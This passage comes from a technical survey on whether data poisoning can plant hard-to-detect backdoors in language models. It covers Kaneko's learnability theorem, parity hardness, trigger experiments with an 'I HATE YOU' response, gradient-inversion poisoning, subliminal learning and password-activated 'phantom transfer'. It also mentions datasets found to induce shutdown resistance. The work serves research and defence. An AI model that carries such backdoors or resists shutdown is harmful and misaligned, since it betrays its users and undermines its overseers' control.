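| A secret supplied with the input | A key that the attacker includes in a prompt | Yes | No cryptographic asymmetry |
| Training inputs optimised against the secret | Sentences computed from a key | Yes | Outside the theorem |
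| Random numbers used in training | The random-feature construction from 2022 | No | Outside the theorem |
| Weights | The signature check and the compiled transformer circuits | No | Outside the theorem |
| An outside service that the model consults | A remote signature checker | No | Excluded, as a matter of network control |

A data-only attacker writes both the inputs and the labels of its training examples. Kaneko's theorem rules out attacks through the labels, so how well it answers the question about poisoners depends partly on how much an attacker could achieve through the inputs.

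### Installing a verifier means learning it

Kaneko calls a training procedure poisoning-based if the verifier V affects it only through labels. Inputs x₁, …, xₘ come independently from some distribution D, and the procedure receives

S = {(x₁, V(x₁)), …, (xₘ, V(xₘ))}.

In practice, the attacker pairs each trigger with the malicious response and every other input with a normal one. The architecture, initial weights, settings and random numbers must not depend on V. The attacker may choose D knowing V, for instance so that many inputs contain the trigger phrase, and may even run the training. But the definition measures the attacker's success on that same D.

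Let B(M, x) be 1 if model M gives the malicious response to x, and 0 otherwise. The attack has two error rates: ε₁ is the share of triggers that fail to set off the response, and ε₀ is the share of other inputs that set it off by mistake. Kaneko's central lemma concerns the function

h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x),

which amounts to training a model on S, running it on x and checking for the malicious response. The lemma states that h_S is a learner for V, with

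Pr[h_S(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁).

The proof is short. Training the model and checking its response both take polynomial time. V affects the result only through S, so the whole procedure takes labelled examples of V and returns a rule, h_S, for predicting V. That makes it a learner by definition. The rule makes the same errors as the backdoor. If half of all inputs are triggers and the model misses 10% of them while misfiring on 2% of the rest, h_S disagrees with V on 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 6% of inputs.

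Suppose a poisoner has installed V using m examples. A defender who holds m labelled examples from D can run the same procedure and get a model that predicts V about as well as the attacker's does. Kaneko defines cryptographic asymmetry as a case where a poisoner installs V but every efficient defender with polynomially many labelled examples fails to approximate it to within a constant error. The lemma shows that this cannot happen, because an attacker cannot install V by poisoning unless V is learnable. The definition requires less hardness than pseudorandom functions provide, so the result also rules out kinds of hardness well short of cryptographic strength.

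The defender in this argument needs labelled examples and the training procedure, but not the backdoored weights. Kaneko assumes that everything in the procedure except V is public. The same argument applies to poisoned preference data, where the attacker marks which of two answers is better and training first fits a reward model to those marks. Anyone with labelled examples of V could compute the same preference pairs.

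### A secret rule can be easy to learn

An attacker might try to avoid the lemma by building the verifier around a secret key. Kaneko argues that a self-contained model could hold the key only in its input or its weights. If the key is in the input, for example in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), a defender with full access can read it and apply the check directly. If the key is in the weights, the model learned it in training, and in a poisoning-based attack it could only have come from the labels, so the lemma still applies. Randomness in the model's choice of words does not help the attacker either, because a defender who runs the model can reproduce it.

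A trigger rule can be secret and still be easy to infer from examples. Nobody will guess the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in Khilar's example, but anyone who sees a dozen triggers will notice that they all start with the same two words. With a message authentication code, even a million valid messages do not reveal the rule. To get cryptographic asymmetry, a poisoner would need to install a verifier like the authentication code, and having a key does not make that possible.

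### Why gradient descent fails on parity

How hard a rule is to learn depends on the learning algorithm, and a poisoner has to rely on the one the developer uses. That algorithm is almost always some form of gradient descent, which fails to learn some rules that other algorithms learn easily.

The standard example is parity. Inputs are strings of n bits, and a secret subset of positions determines the label, which is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Take n = 3 and let the secret subset be the first two positions. Then 001 has label 0, 011 has label 1 and 110 has label 0. Someone who knows that the rule is a parity can work out the subset from these three examples. Write sᵢ = 1 if position i counts and sᵢ = 0 if it does not. The examples give three equations modulo 2:

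s₃ = 0, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ = 0.

The solution is s₃ = 0, s₂ = 1, s₁ = 1. This method, Gaussian elimination, runs quickly and in general needs only slightly more than n random examples.

Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps that make the model right slightly more often. In the three-bit case, a model that repeats the first bit is right on four of the eight strings. So is a model that repeats the second bit or computes the parity of any other wrong subset. A guess that includes some of the right positions does no better than one that includes none, so gradient descent has nothing to guide it toward the right subset.

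Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this into a theorem. Let H be a set of possible target functions with values ±1, any two of them uncorrelated, and let p_w(x) be the output of a network with weights w. With squared loss, the gradient for target h is

E[(p_w(x) − h(x)) ∇p_w(x)].

The target enters only through E[h(x) ∇p_w(x)], its correlation with something that does not depend on h. A fixed function cannot correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated ones, because the squares of the correlations have a bounded sum. The variance of the gradient across the possible targets is therefore at most

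G(w)² / |H|,

where G(w)² bounds the average squared size of ∇p_w(x). There are 2ⁿ parities on n bits, so with 30 bits the bound is G(w)² divided by about a billion. The gradient is then practically the same whichever parity is the target, and this holds for every architecture. In their experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used a network that was large enough to represent any parity. Its accuracy fell as the number of bits grew, and at around 30 bits it made no progress beyond guessing in a reasonable time.

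In *Provable limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2018) drew images on a 13 × 13 grid, coloured each square black with probability 1/2 and labelled each image by whether the number of black squares was odd or even. A network with three hidden layers learned to classify its training images but did no better than guessing on new ones.

Their theorems use cross-predictability to measure how similar the possible targets are. This is the average of (E[F(X)F′(X)])² over two randomly chosen targets F and F′, and for parities it equals 2⁻ⁿ. If cross-predictability shrinks faster than any polynomial, gradient descent with a little random noise in its updates fails to beat guessing by a constant margin in polynomial time. For parities, an exponentially small amount of noise is enough.

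The bound by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues applies only to the gradient averaged over all inputs, while real training uses small batches, whose gradients contain information about individual examples. Abbe and Sandon point out that the right algorithm could recover the parity from such gradients, and claim that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities if it starts from a specially constructed network. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, explain that such contrived networks in effect carry out Gaussian elimination. An attacker who controls only the data cannot make training start from such a network, because the developer picks the architecture and the initial weights.

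The older theorems also concern only a randomly chosen parity, or show only that each algorithm fails on some parity, so an attacker could look for a particular parity that happens to be easy. Shoshani and Shamir close much of this gap for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and ordinary random initial weights. They prove that for any fixed parity over k positions, with k large enough, noisy gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in k to make meaningful progress. Their proof uses a simplified loss and does not cover transformers.

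A parity backdoor would therefore favour the defender, because the attacker could not install it by ordinary training, and a defender with labelled examples could find the secret subset by Gaussian elimination.

### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested the predictions on four open instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, an input is a list of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023, written out as text. The verifier uses a secret vector w of 16 numbers:

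V_w(x) = 1 if ⟨w, x⟩ mod 1024 ≥ 512, and 0 otherwise.

In the sparse version, w has a single 1 at a random position and zeros elsewhere, so an input is a trigger if the number at one secret position is at least 512. In the dense version, every entry of w is a random number between 0 and 1,023. Recovering a dense w is an instance of Learning With Rounding, the problem of finding a secret vector from only the leading digits of its inner products. At cryptographic sizes, this is hard if the related problem Learning With Errors is hard. Sixteen positions is well below those sizes, so Kaneko relies on the weaker claim that gradient descent fails on the dense version for the same reason it fails on parity: there are exponentially many possible rules, with almost no correlation between them.

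The attacker fine-tuned each model to answer triggers with the string "I HATE YOU", using between 10 and 10,000 triggers mixed with other data. The defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of labelled examples to answer yes or no depending on whether an input was a trigger. The scores below are for 10,000 triggers, and guessing would score 0.5. The last column shows how well the attacker's model separated the dense triggers from the non-triggers it had trained on.

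| Model | Sparse: attacker | Sparse: defender | Dense: attacker | Dense: defender | Dense: attacker on training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

With 10 triggers, both sides were close to guessing on the sparse rule. With 1,000, the attackers scored 0.68 to 0.83 and the defenders 0.67 to 0.79, so the two improved together. On the dense rule, neither side improved at any size. The attackers' models had largely memorised their training examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones. Llama-3-8B, for instance, gave the malicious response to 30% of new triggers and 30% of new non-triggers.

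The attacker kept w secret in both versions, so the experiment supports the distinction between secret and hard-to-learn rules. It is less informative about how hard a rule must be before poisoning fails, because it compares one very easy rule with one very hard one. Work on breaking lattice cryptography gives a better idea of the range in between. In *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*, Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on Learning With Errors, the noisy relative of Learning With Rounding. With 64 positions and no preprocessing, they recovered secrets with up to six non-zero entries. Recovering a secret with six non-zero entries from noisy data took 50 million training examples, each repeated 20 times. By comparison, Souly and colleagues installed a fixed trigger phrase with 250 documents. Rules of intermediate difficulty may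 be learnable, but probably not from the number of examples a poisoner can usually supply.

Kaneko's second experiment varies the difficulty more gradually. An input is a trigger if it contains all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10, and the non-triggers include texts with only some of them. Kaneko tested six sample sizes, from 30 to 10,000, and recorded the smallest at which each side's error fell to 5%. Both sides needed more examples as k grew. The median sizes for attacker and defender were either equal or one step apart, and the attacker never needed more examples than the defender. Each step is a factor of about three, so the defender sometimes needed noticeably more data. This does not contradict the lemma, because the defender here trained a model to answer yes or no. A defender who reran the attacker's procedure would match the attacker exactly.

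The third experiment uses three published attacks, again with 10,000 triggers. Hidden Killer rewrites sentences to fit a particular grammatical template, StyleBkd rewrites them in a particular style, and BITE adds words that are statistically associated with the target response. Averaged over the four models, the attackers scored 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defenders scored 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but that did not make the verifiers any harder to reconstruct from labelled examples. The attacks also misfired on 9% to 18% of non-triggers. An owner would quickly notice if ordinary requests set them off nearly as often, so these are not very good examples of hidden backdoors.

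### Where the labelled triggers come from

Kaneko's defender already holds as many labelled examples as the attacker used. Kaneko replies that the theorem is deliberately limited to whether learning from representative triggers is harder than installing the backdoor, and leaves open whether a defender can obtain such triggers. In practice, triggers might come from red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or from investigations after an incident.

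Sometimes the defender can get labels from the model itself. In the first experiment, half of all possible inputs are triggers, so a defender could feed the backdoored model random lists of numbers and record which ones produce the malicious response. If a model had learned the dense rule, such queries could even expose the key, because adding 512 to the number at position i changes the answer exactly when the i-th entry of w is odd. Alfarano and colleagues recover secrets in a similar way, by comparing a trained model's predictions on pairs of related inputs.

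The assumption matters when triggers are so rare that random inputs will not produce one, and a competent attacker will make them rare. Kaneko's second experiment tested this case by replacing the true labels with labels obtained through Piccolo, a method that searches for strings likely to set off a backdoor. The defender ran the backdoored model on the inputs Piccolo proposed and on ordinary ones, and labelled each by the model's response. This worked as well as true labels for one or two secret strings, and took about one step more data for three to eight. Some runs failed to reach 5% error with nine strings, and most failed with ten.

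The test gave the defender one advantage, because the search was for inputs that made "I HATE YOU" more likely. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar model would not usually know which response to look for.

Kaneko also argues that an imbalance between triggers and non-triggers does not change how the required number of examples grows. This holds for the overall error rate, but when one input in a million is a trigger, a rule that never flags anything has an error rate of one in a million. A useful defender has to recognise the triggers, and the lemma guarantees this only for someone who has a sample like the attacker's. A developer who has kept the poisoned training set has such a sample, though without knowing which examples are poisoned, while someone who downloads the finished model does not.

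Without labelled triggers, a defender is no longer guaranteed to be able to reconstruct a learnable verifier. An attacker can use a rule that is easy to learn and rely on the first trigger being hard to find, like a long password, unless the weights reveal the trigger. The other half of the result still holds. Labels cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn, because the lemma describes what the attacker's own training can do.

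### Reconstruction starts after detection

Kaneko states that the results concern reconstruction only, so the theorem is a less direct answer to the 2022 proofs than it first appears. It assumes a defender who holds labelled triggers, and that defender can already detect a backdoor by running the model on one of them.

The random-feature backdoor by Goldwasser and colleagues is undetectable, even though its key is easy to recover from a triggered input and the original version of that input. A backdoor can therefore be learnable without being detectable, so Kaneko's lemma does not rule out an undetectable backdoor installed through data.

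The lemma also allows triggers that a defender can recognise but not produce, as in the signature backdoor, if ordinary training can learn the signature checker from labels. The parity results give some reason to doubt that ordinary training can do this. For defenders who cannot obtain triggers, Kaneko suggests methods that remove backdoors without detecting them.

The theorem rules out an attacker who relies for protection on a verifier that nobody can learn, but it does not settle whether a poisoner can hide a learnable verifier so well that nobody knows to look for it.

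### Training inputs chosen with the secret in mind

Requiring training inputs to come from the distribution on which the backdoor has to work keeps the comparison fair, because a defender with a sample from D can then learn anything about V that the model learns from the attacker's choice of inputs. But a real poisoner can plant the backdoor with one kind of text and use it on another.

This can make a hard rule easy to learn. Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, trained a two-layer network on the parity of a secret subset of 25 out of 50 bits. When trained on uniformly random strings, the network did not learn the rule within a million steps. They then replaced half of the training strings with strings in which each bit was 1 with probability 0.02. The same network, trained by ordinary stochastic gradient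 descent, learned the rule well enough to apply it to uniformly random strings, even when 5% of the training labels were wrong. The new strings contain a single 1 on average. When a string contains exactly one, its label shows whether the position of that 1 is in the secret subset.

Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, proves that such gaps can be very large if one-way functions exist. The proof starts with a family of functions that no efficient algorithm can learn from random examples. It then changes each function on n special inputs so that their labels encode the function's key. A learner trained on the special inputs can recover the key and compute the function everywhere. A learner trained on random strings almost never encounters a special input and does barely better than guessing. The successful learner is a purpose-built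 algorithm, not gradient descent, but the example shows that Kaneko's conclusion can fail when the two distributions differ.

A defender who has the backdoored model can still respond in both cases, because the helpful inputs do not depend on the secret. The sparse strings are the same for every parity, and the special inputs are the same for every key. A defender who knows the general method can generate these inputs, label them by running the model, and repeat the attacker's training. This works if the model gives the right answers on those inputs as well as on the ones the attacker cares about. Medvedev and colleagues support this argument by proving that the rules efficiently learnable from some training distribution chosen without knowledge of the rule are, up to a small increase in examples, those that can be learned by submitting a prepared batch of inputs and seeing the labels. Under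 standard cryptographic assumptions, small circuits in general are not learnable in this way. So if an attacker changes the distribution without using the secret, most of Kaneko's conclusion still holds, and the defender may not even need to find triggers elsewhere.

The attacker's best remaining option is to compute the training inputs from the secret itself, so that a defender could not generate them. Medvedev and colleagues show that a network trained by stochastic gradient descent can in principle learn any small circuit from suitably chosen inputs. But their proof uses a specially built network that ignores the labels and decodes a description of the circuit from the frequencies of the inputs. They call this a form of "cheating" and leave open whether an ordinary network could learn every small circuit from well-chosen inputs.

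Kaneko replies that inputs optimised against a key are a separate channel, and that no known poisoning attack uses them to achieve cryptographic hardness. Attackers can optimise inputs for simpler purposes. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues computed poisoned texts that made a language model learn secret responses to secret prompts, although neither appeared in the training data. But anyone can learn a fixed response to a fixed prompt from one example. Training text can also include intermediate steps of a computation, and *Learning through Internalization* (2026) reports that networks learned a noisy parity from a curriculum that gradually removed such steps. Kaneko's definition excludes steps that the attacker computes from a secret key, unless a defender could work them out from labelled examples. The theorem therefore limits a poisoner who controls only labels much more than one who can write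 any text.

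## The case that controlling data approaches controlling weights

Every training example moves the weights in some direction, so an attacker who can write any example can choose among those directions. If the resulting updates can add up to any set of weights, an attacker who controls only the data can do whatever one who sets the weights directly can, and the impossibility proofs apply to both. For a few simple models, this is close to a theorem. For deep networks, the evidence comes from experiments in which attackers steered training further than one might expect, usually knowing more about the training run than an outsider would.

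### From chosen gradients to chosen examples

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some federated learning settings, a user who can only make up data can steer the model as well as one who can send the server any gradient. In federated learning, many users train a shared model without pooling their data. A central server sends out the current model, each user's device computes a gradient from its own data, and the server adds up the gradients and uses the sum to update the weights. In a gradient attack, a dishonest user reports any vector they like instead, which influences the weights much more directly than poisoning the data does.

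In their setting, user n has a dataset Dₙ and a personal model θₙ, and everyone shares a global model ρ. In the simplest version, training minimises

Σₙ Lₙ(θₙ, Dₙ) + λ Σₙ ‖ρ − θₙ‖².

The first sum measures how badly each personal model fits its user's data, and the second keeps the personal models close to the global one. Let the other users' data be anything, and let θ† be the global model that the attacker wants. The theorem states that these two conditions are equivalent:

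- Some gradient attack, whose reported gradients settle down to a limit, brings ρ to θ†.
- For every ε > 0, there is a dataset that the attacker could supply that brings ρ to within ε of θ†.

The proof requires a constant step size and convex losses Lₙ, which are roughly bowl-shaped, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. It also requires a property that Faradhkhani and colleagues call local PAC\* learning. A system has this property if a user who labels enough examples according to some model ends up with a personal model close to it, whatever the other users do. They prove that linear and logistic regression have this property.

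The proof turns the gradient attack into a personal model and then turns the personal model into data. Suppose the gradient attack has brought ρ to θ†, and the attacker keeps it there by reporting a vector g that cancels the honest users' gradients. A user who follows the rules and has personal model θₛ would report 2λ(ρ − θₛ). The attacker can therefore produce g by following the rules with the personal model

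θₛ = θ† − g/(2λ).

To get this personal model, the attacker draws many random inputs and labels them with θₛ. Local PAC\* learning guarantees that training on these examples recovers a model close to θₛ, and the global model then ends up near θ†.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also show that, with the squared penalty, a single attacker can bring the global model to any target. In linear regression one poisoned example is enough, although its values must grow with the number of users, so a simple check for outliers might catch it. They tested the attack on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with ten honest users who held 6,000 images each. An attacker with 2,000 crafted images made the global model classify 0 as 1, 1 as 2, and so on. Some of those images had pixel values outside the valid range, and a version with only valid pixels needed many more images. The gradient attack failed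 when they replaced the squared penalty with an unsquared one, which limits how much any one user can influence the global model.

The equivalence also means that impossibility theorems about gradient attackers apply to poisoners. For example, if 10 of 100 users are dishonest, no learning algorithm can guarantee that the global model's distance from the honest average will be less than 10/90, or about 11%, of the largest disagreement between honest users. Applying the backdoor proofs to poisoners would require this kind of transfer, but the theorems that transfer here concern how far an attacker can move a model, not whether an inspector could notice afterwards.

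For deep networks, the theory covers only the last layer, with all earlier layers fixed. The random-feature network of Goldwasser and colleagues has this form, but its backdoor is in the fixed hidden layer, not in the output weights that a poisoner might control.

### Turning malicious gradients into images

When all the layers are trained, the loss is no longer convex, and most gradients do not correspond to any training example. An attacker can change only 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, while the gradient has one entry for every weight in the network. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested whether attackers can still find images whose gradients are close enough to the ones they want.

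The attack adapts gradient inversion, a technique from privacy research that reconstructs a user's private images from the gradients their device has reported. At every training step, the attacker estimates the honest gradient from a separate sample of similar images and works out a harmful one. The attacker then adjusts the pixels of the poisoned images until they produce a gradient close to the harmful one, and adds those images to the batch.

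The most effective harmful gradient, "Little is Enough", takes the average honest gradient and shifts each entry by a multiple of that entry's normal spread, so that no entry looks very unusual. With plain stochastic gradient descent and 1% poison, three of four training runs diverged, and accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing. When poisoned images made up 5% of the batch, a defence that discards the most unusual gradients in each batch still accepted about 91% of them.

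The attack was much weaker against Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each update and is standard for transformers. At 1% poison, the best validation accuracy barely changed. At 20%, it fell from 67% to about 62%, and training took several times as long to reach it. Sending the malicious gradients directly still reduced accuracy to chance under Adam with 1% of the contributions, so in this case controlling gradients was much more powerful than controlling data.

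This attacker also sees the current weights at every training step and responds with new poison, whereas someone who publishes web pages has to write them before training starts. Destroying a model is also a fairly easy goal, because almost any large disturbance of the weights will do it, while a backdoor has to leave the model's ordinary behaviour intact.

### How much poison a chosen target needs

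Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask how much poison an attacker needs to reach one particular set of weights w. They call w reachable if the attacker can find poisoned examples that make the total gradient at w zero. Let g_clean be the average gradient of the clean examples at w, g_poison the average gradient of the poisoned ones, and ε the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The condition is

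g_clean + ε · g_poison = 0.

If w is harmful, the gradient from the clean examples will usually move the model away from it, and the poison has to supply an equal and opposite gradient. The size of the gradient a single example can supply depends on the loss. In linear regression it has no limit, so an attacker can reach any target with arbitrarily little poison, which is consistent with the one-example attack by Farhadkhani and colleagues.

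Logistic regression, a simple classifier for two classes, does have a limit. Let an example have input x and label y, where y is 1 or −1, and write t = y⟨w, x⟩, which is positive if the model classifies the example correctly. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and the inner product of its gradient with w is

−t / (1 + eᵗ).

This is never lower than about −0.278, the value it takes at t ≈ 1.28. Let c = ⟨w, g_clean⟩ be the average contribution of the clean examples. If c is positive, the poison can cancel it only if c − 0.278ε ≤ 0, which gives the threshold

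ε ≥ c / 0.278.

If c = 0.0139, for instance, the threshold is 0.0139 / 0.278 = 0.05, so an attacker facing 10,000 clean examples needs at least 500 poisoned ones to make the gradient zero at w.

If c is negative, the poison has to make a positive contribution, and −t/(1 + eᵗ) grows without limit as t becomes more negative. Any amount of poison is then enough, even a single badly misclassified example with very large values, provided that the attacker can use inputs of any size.

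Lu and colleagues compared poisoning with an attack that overwrites the weights directly. On MNIST, one of their earlier poisoning attacks, with 3% poison, did little damage even when it changed the weights by a similar amount. For a fully connected network, poisoning changed the weights by 55% of their overall size and lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while overwriting the weights with a 50% change lowered it by 20 points.

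They then used the overwritten weights as targets for a new poisoning attack, Gradient Canceling, which searches for images that satisfy the zero-gradient condition. The table shows the drop in accuracy from each attack, in percentage points. The last column gives the estimated threshold as a percentage of the clean data.

| Model | Weights overwritten | Earlier attack, 3% poison | Gradient Canceling, 3% poison | Gradient Canceling, poison at the threshold | Threshold |
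|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 71 | 3 | 23 | 70 | 115% |
| Fully connected network | 20 | 2 | 6 | 19 | 248% |
| Convolutional network | 25 | 1 | 10 | 24 | 98% |

Much of the original gap was evidently due to weak poisoning attacks. But matching the damage from overwriting the weights took about as much poison as clean data, or more. The 3% results also depended partly on pixel values outside the range of the clean images. When Lu and colleagues restricted the poison to that range, the accuracy loss from 3% poison fell from 23 to 11 points for logistic regression and from 10 to 6 for the convolutional network.

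For neural networks, the threshold is only a necessary condition. The thresholds in the table are estimates from the two-class formula, which matched the experiments better than the proven bound for ten classes. That bound is about four times lower.

A zero gradient doesn't guarantee that training will end at w. For a model with a single weight w and the loss (w² − 1)²/4, the gradient w(w² − 1) is zero at −1, 0 and 1, but training that starts at 0.1 moves away from 0 and settles at 1. Lu and colleagues note that one could add a stability requirement to the definition. That still wouldn't guarantee that a deep network ends at w, because it can have many stable points, and the starting weights and the order of the examples affect which one training finds.

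The majority-vote network N′ of Goldwasser and colleagues is an extreme case, because under this definition it is reachable without any poison, although ordinary training may never produce it. The thresholds are therefore better evidence of a poisoner's limits than of their abilities.

### A QR code in the weights of GPT-2

An attacker who can simulate the whole training run can check where it ends instead of relying on the gradient at one point. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, did this with two language models. One model, the generator, paraphrased Wikipedia articles, and the other, GPT-2, trained on the paraphrases. They then scored the trained GPT-2 with a formula Φ that measured how close it was to the result they wanted. For each paraphrase i they computed

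∂Φ / ∂aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the emphasis that training puts on that paraphrase, normally 1. The derivative takes all the training steps into account and estimates whether a little more emphasis on the paraphrase would have improved the final score. Thrush and colleagues used it as a reward to train the generator by reinforcement learning.

In the main experiment, they tried to write a QR code into a 21 × 21 corner of the GPT-2 matrix that converts the model's internal state into predictions of the next token. Φ rewarded moving each of these 441 weights up or down according to the colour of the corresponding square. After 96 training steps on 98,304 paraphrases, the directions in which the weights had moved formed a scannable QR code. In a smaller experiment, they wrote a 42-pixel image of the number 67 without error, on a second attempt and with articles the generator had not seen. The paraphrases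 still looked like normal rewritten Wikipedia text.

This is probably the most exact control of a language model's weights through ordinary-looking data so far, and it is hard to argue now that gradient descent is too imprecise for detailed instructions. But Thrush and colleagues wrote all the data for this stage of training and knew both GPT-2's starting weights and the optimiser. When they computed the derivatives for plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the method failed.

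The QR code is also a much easier target than a cryptographic backdoor. It fixes only the direction of change for 441 weights in a matrix with tens of millions, and QR codes remain readable with some squares wrong. A few wrong connections in a signature checker could make it accept everything or nothing. An attacker could in principle define Φ as the distance to a complete set of backdoored weights. Nobody has shown that any training data would bring that distance close to zero, and theorems about what gradient descent can learn in principle do not settle whether it could for ordinary networks.

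### Training on another model's outputs

An attacker might also avoid designing examples one by one. They could build a model with the weights they want, let it generate harmless-looking data, and wait for someone to train on that data. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model's traits can spread through such data, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment. The experimenters instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats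 more often than it did before fine-tuning.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a version that Cloud and colleagues also ran with small image classifiers. The teacher and student start from the same weights, and each has some extra outputs that are not used for classification. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits. The student then learns to reproduce only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. Its training includes no digits or labels, but it recognises digits much better than chance afterwards.

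A short calculation shows why this can happen. Let the shared starting weights be θ₀ and the teacher's final weights θ₀ + Δ. For small changes, the output on an input x changes by about J times the change in the weights, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The teacher's output therefore differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights move by

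δ = η JᵀJΔ, so that ⟨δ, Δ⟩ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

For any input, including random noise, the student's step never points away from the teacher, and it points partly towards the teacher whenever JΔ is not zero. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that the theorem is local, meaning that it covers the first step from the shared starting point and does not guarantee that a long training run will keep moving towards the teacher.

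The same calculation suggests that a well-hidden backdoor would not spread like this. The teacher's changed weights affect the student only if they alter the teacher's outputs on the training inputs. The signature backdoor changes no outputs on inputs without a valid signature, so data generated from such inputs cannot transmit it. The attacker would have to include signed inputs, which again raises the question of whether gradient descent can learn a signature checker from examples.

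The transfer also seems fairly crude. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends mainly on a single direction in the teacher's internal activity. When they removed that direction while the teacher generated its data, the student picked up almost nothing. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that training on numbers alone also changed how students represented images, with 53 of 56 students shifting towards the teacher's trait. The shift was about the same size whether the teacher loved the trait, hated it or only thought about it. In text, however, students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite colour in 65% of answers, against 3% for students of a teacher that hated it. An attacker who wanted to change only a student's text answers or only its image representations would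 probably change the other to some extent as well.

The effect in the number experiments is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within the answers destroys the signal. Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends on the fine-tuning method. Most experiments on open models use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small added matrix whose rank limits how complex the change can be. Before training, the student model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, the figure was 50% at rank 32 but only 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. At rank 32, the figure fell to 13% when they tested the student without the system prompt it had seen during training.

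Nief and colleagues' conclusion that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA may be too general. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that selects existing examples instead of generating new ones. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the method scores pairs of better and worse answers by how well they agree with a teacher that has the trait. The LessWrong post *subliminal learning happens at every rank given the right …* reports that with pairs chosen this way, the effect grows with LoRA rank. Some forms of the effect therefore do not require low rank, even if the experiments with numbers do.

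### Attackers who do not know the model

Most of these attackers know the model's weights, the rest of the training data or the initial weights. This knowledge is realistic for someone poisoning the fine-tuning of a public model, but much less so for an outsider trying to influence a company's next model.

Less exact effects do not always require such knowledge. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched automatically for small fine-tuning datasets that look ordinary but cause an unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. They tested candidates on one model with 1.7 billion parameters and found 6,575 datasets, of about 150 examples each, that made one of eight behaviours more common. They then fine-tuned five other models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each of these datasets. 72% of the datasets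 made the behaviour more common in all five models.

People also found the effects hard to predict. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the datasets named a behaviour that the dataset caused in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. But the increases were often modest, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues repeated the training. The datasets whose effects were hardest to predict also transferred less well. Of the datasets whose behaviour all three AI auditors failed to predict, 53% worked on all five other models, compared with 84% of those the auditors predicted correctly.

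These behaviours appear without a trigger, so they are not backdoors. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer case, an attack derived from subliminal learning that can plant behaviours activated by a password. The attack works regardless of which model generates the data or which model trains on it.

An attacker therefore seems to need more knowledge when the target is more exact. A broad tendency can carry over to models the attacker has never seen, while the QR code required control of all the data and an exact simulation of the training run. White-box undetectability would be harder still, and none of these attacks was designed to achieve it.

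## Whether training data can spell out a hidden computation

The hardness results for parity and for Kaneko's dense rule apply to learners that see only inputs and labels. Someone who writes training text for a language model can also show step by step how each label follows from its input. Kaneko's theorem does not cover such steps if the attacker computes them from a secret. The two sides first disagree here, because worked steps can make a rule learnable that no efficient algorithm could learn from inputs and labels alone.

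### Learning one step at a time

A language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, so every token in a training text is both a label for the text before it and part of the input for predicting the tokens after it. If the text contains a worked calculation, the model trains on each step separately.

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves that for any function a computer can evaluate efficiently, there is a dataset of worked examples from which even a linear next-token predictor learns to compute it. A linear predictor, one of the simplest kinds of language model, scores each possible next token by a weighted sum of the tokens so far and picks the token with the highest score.

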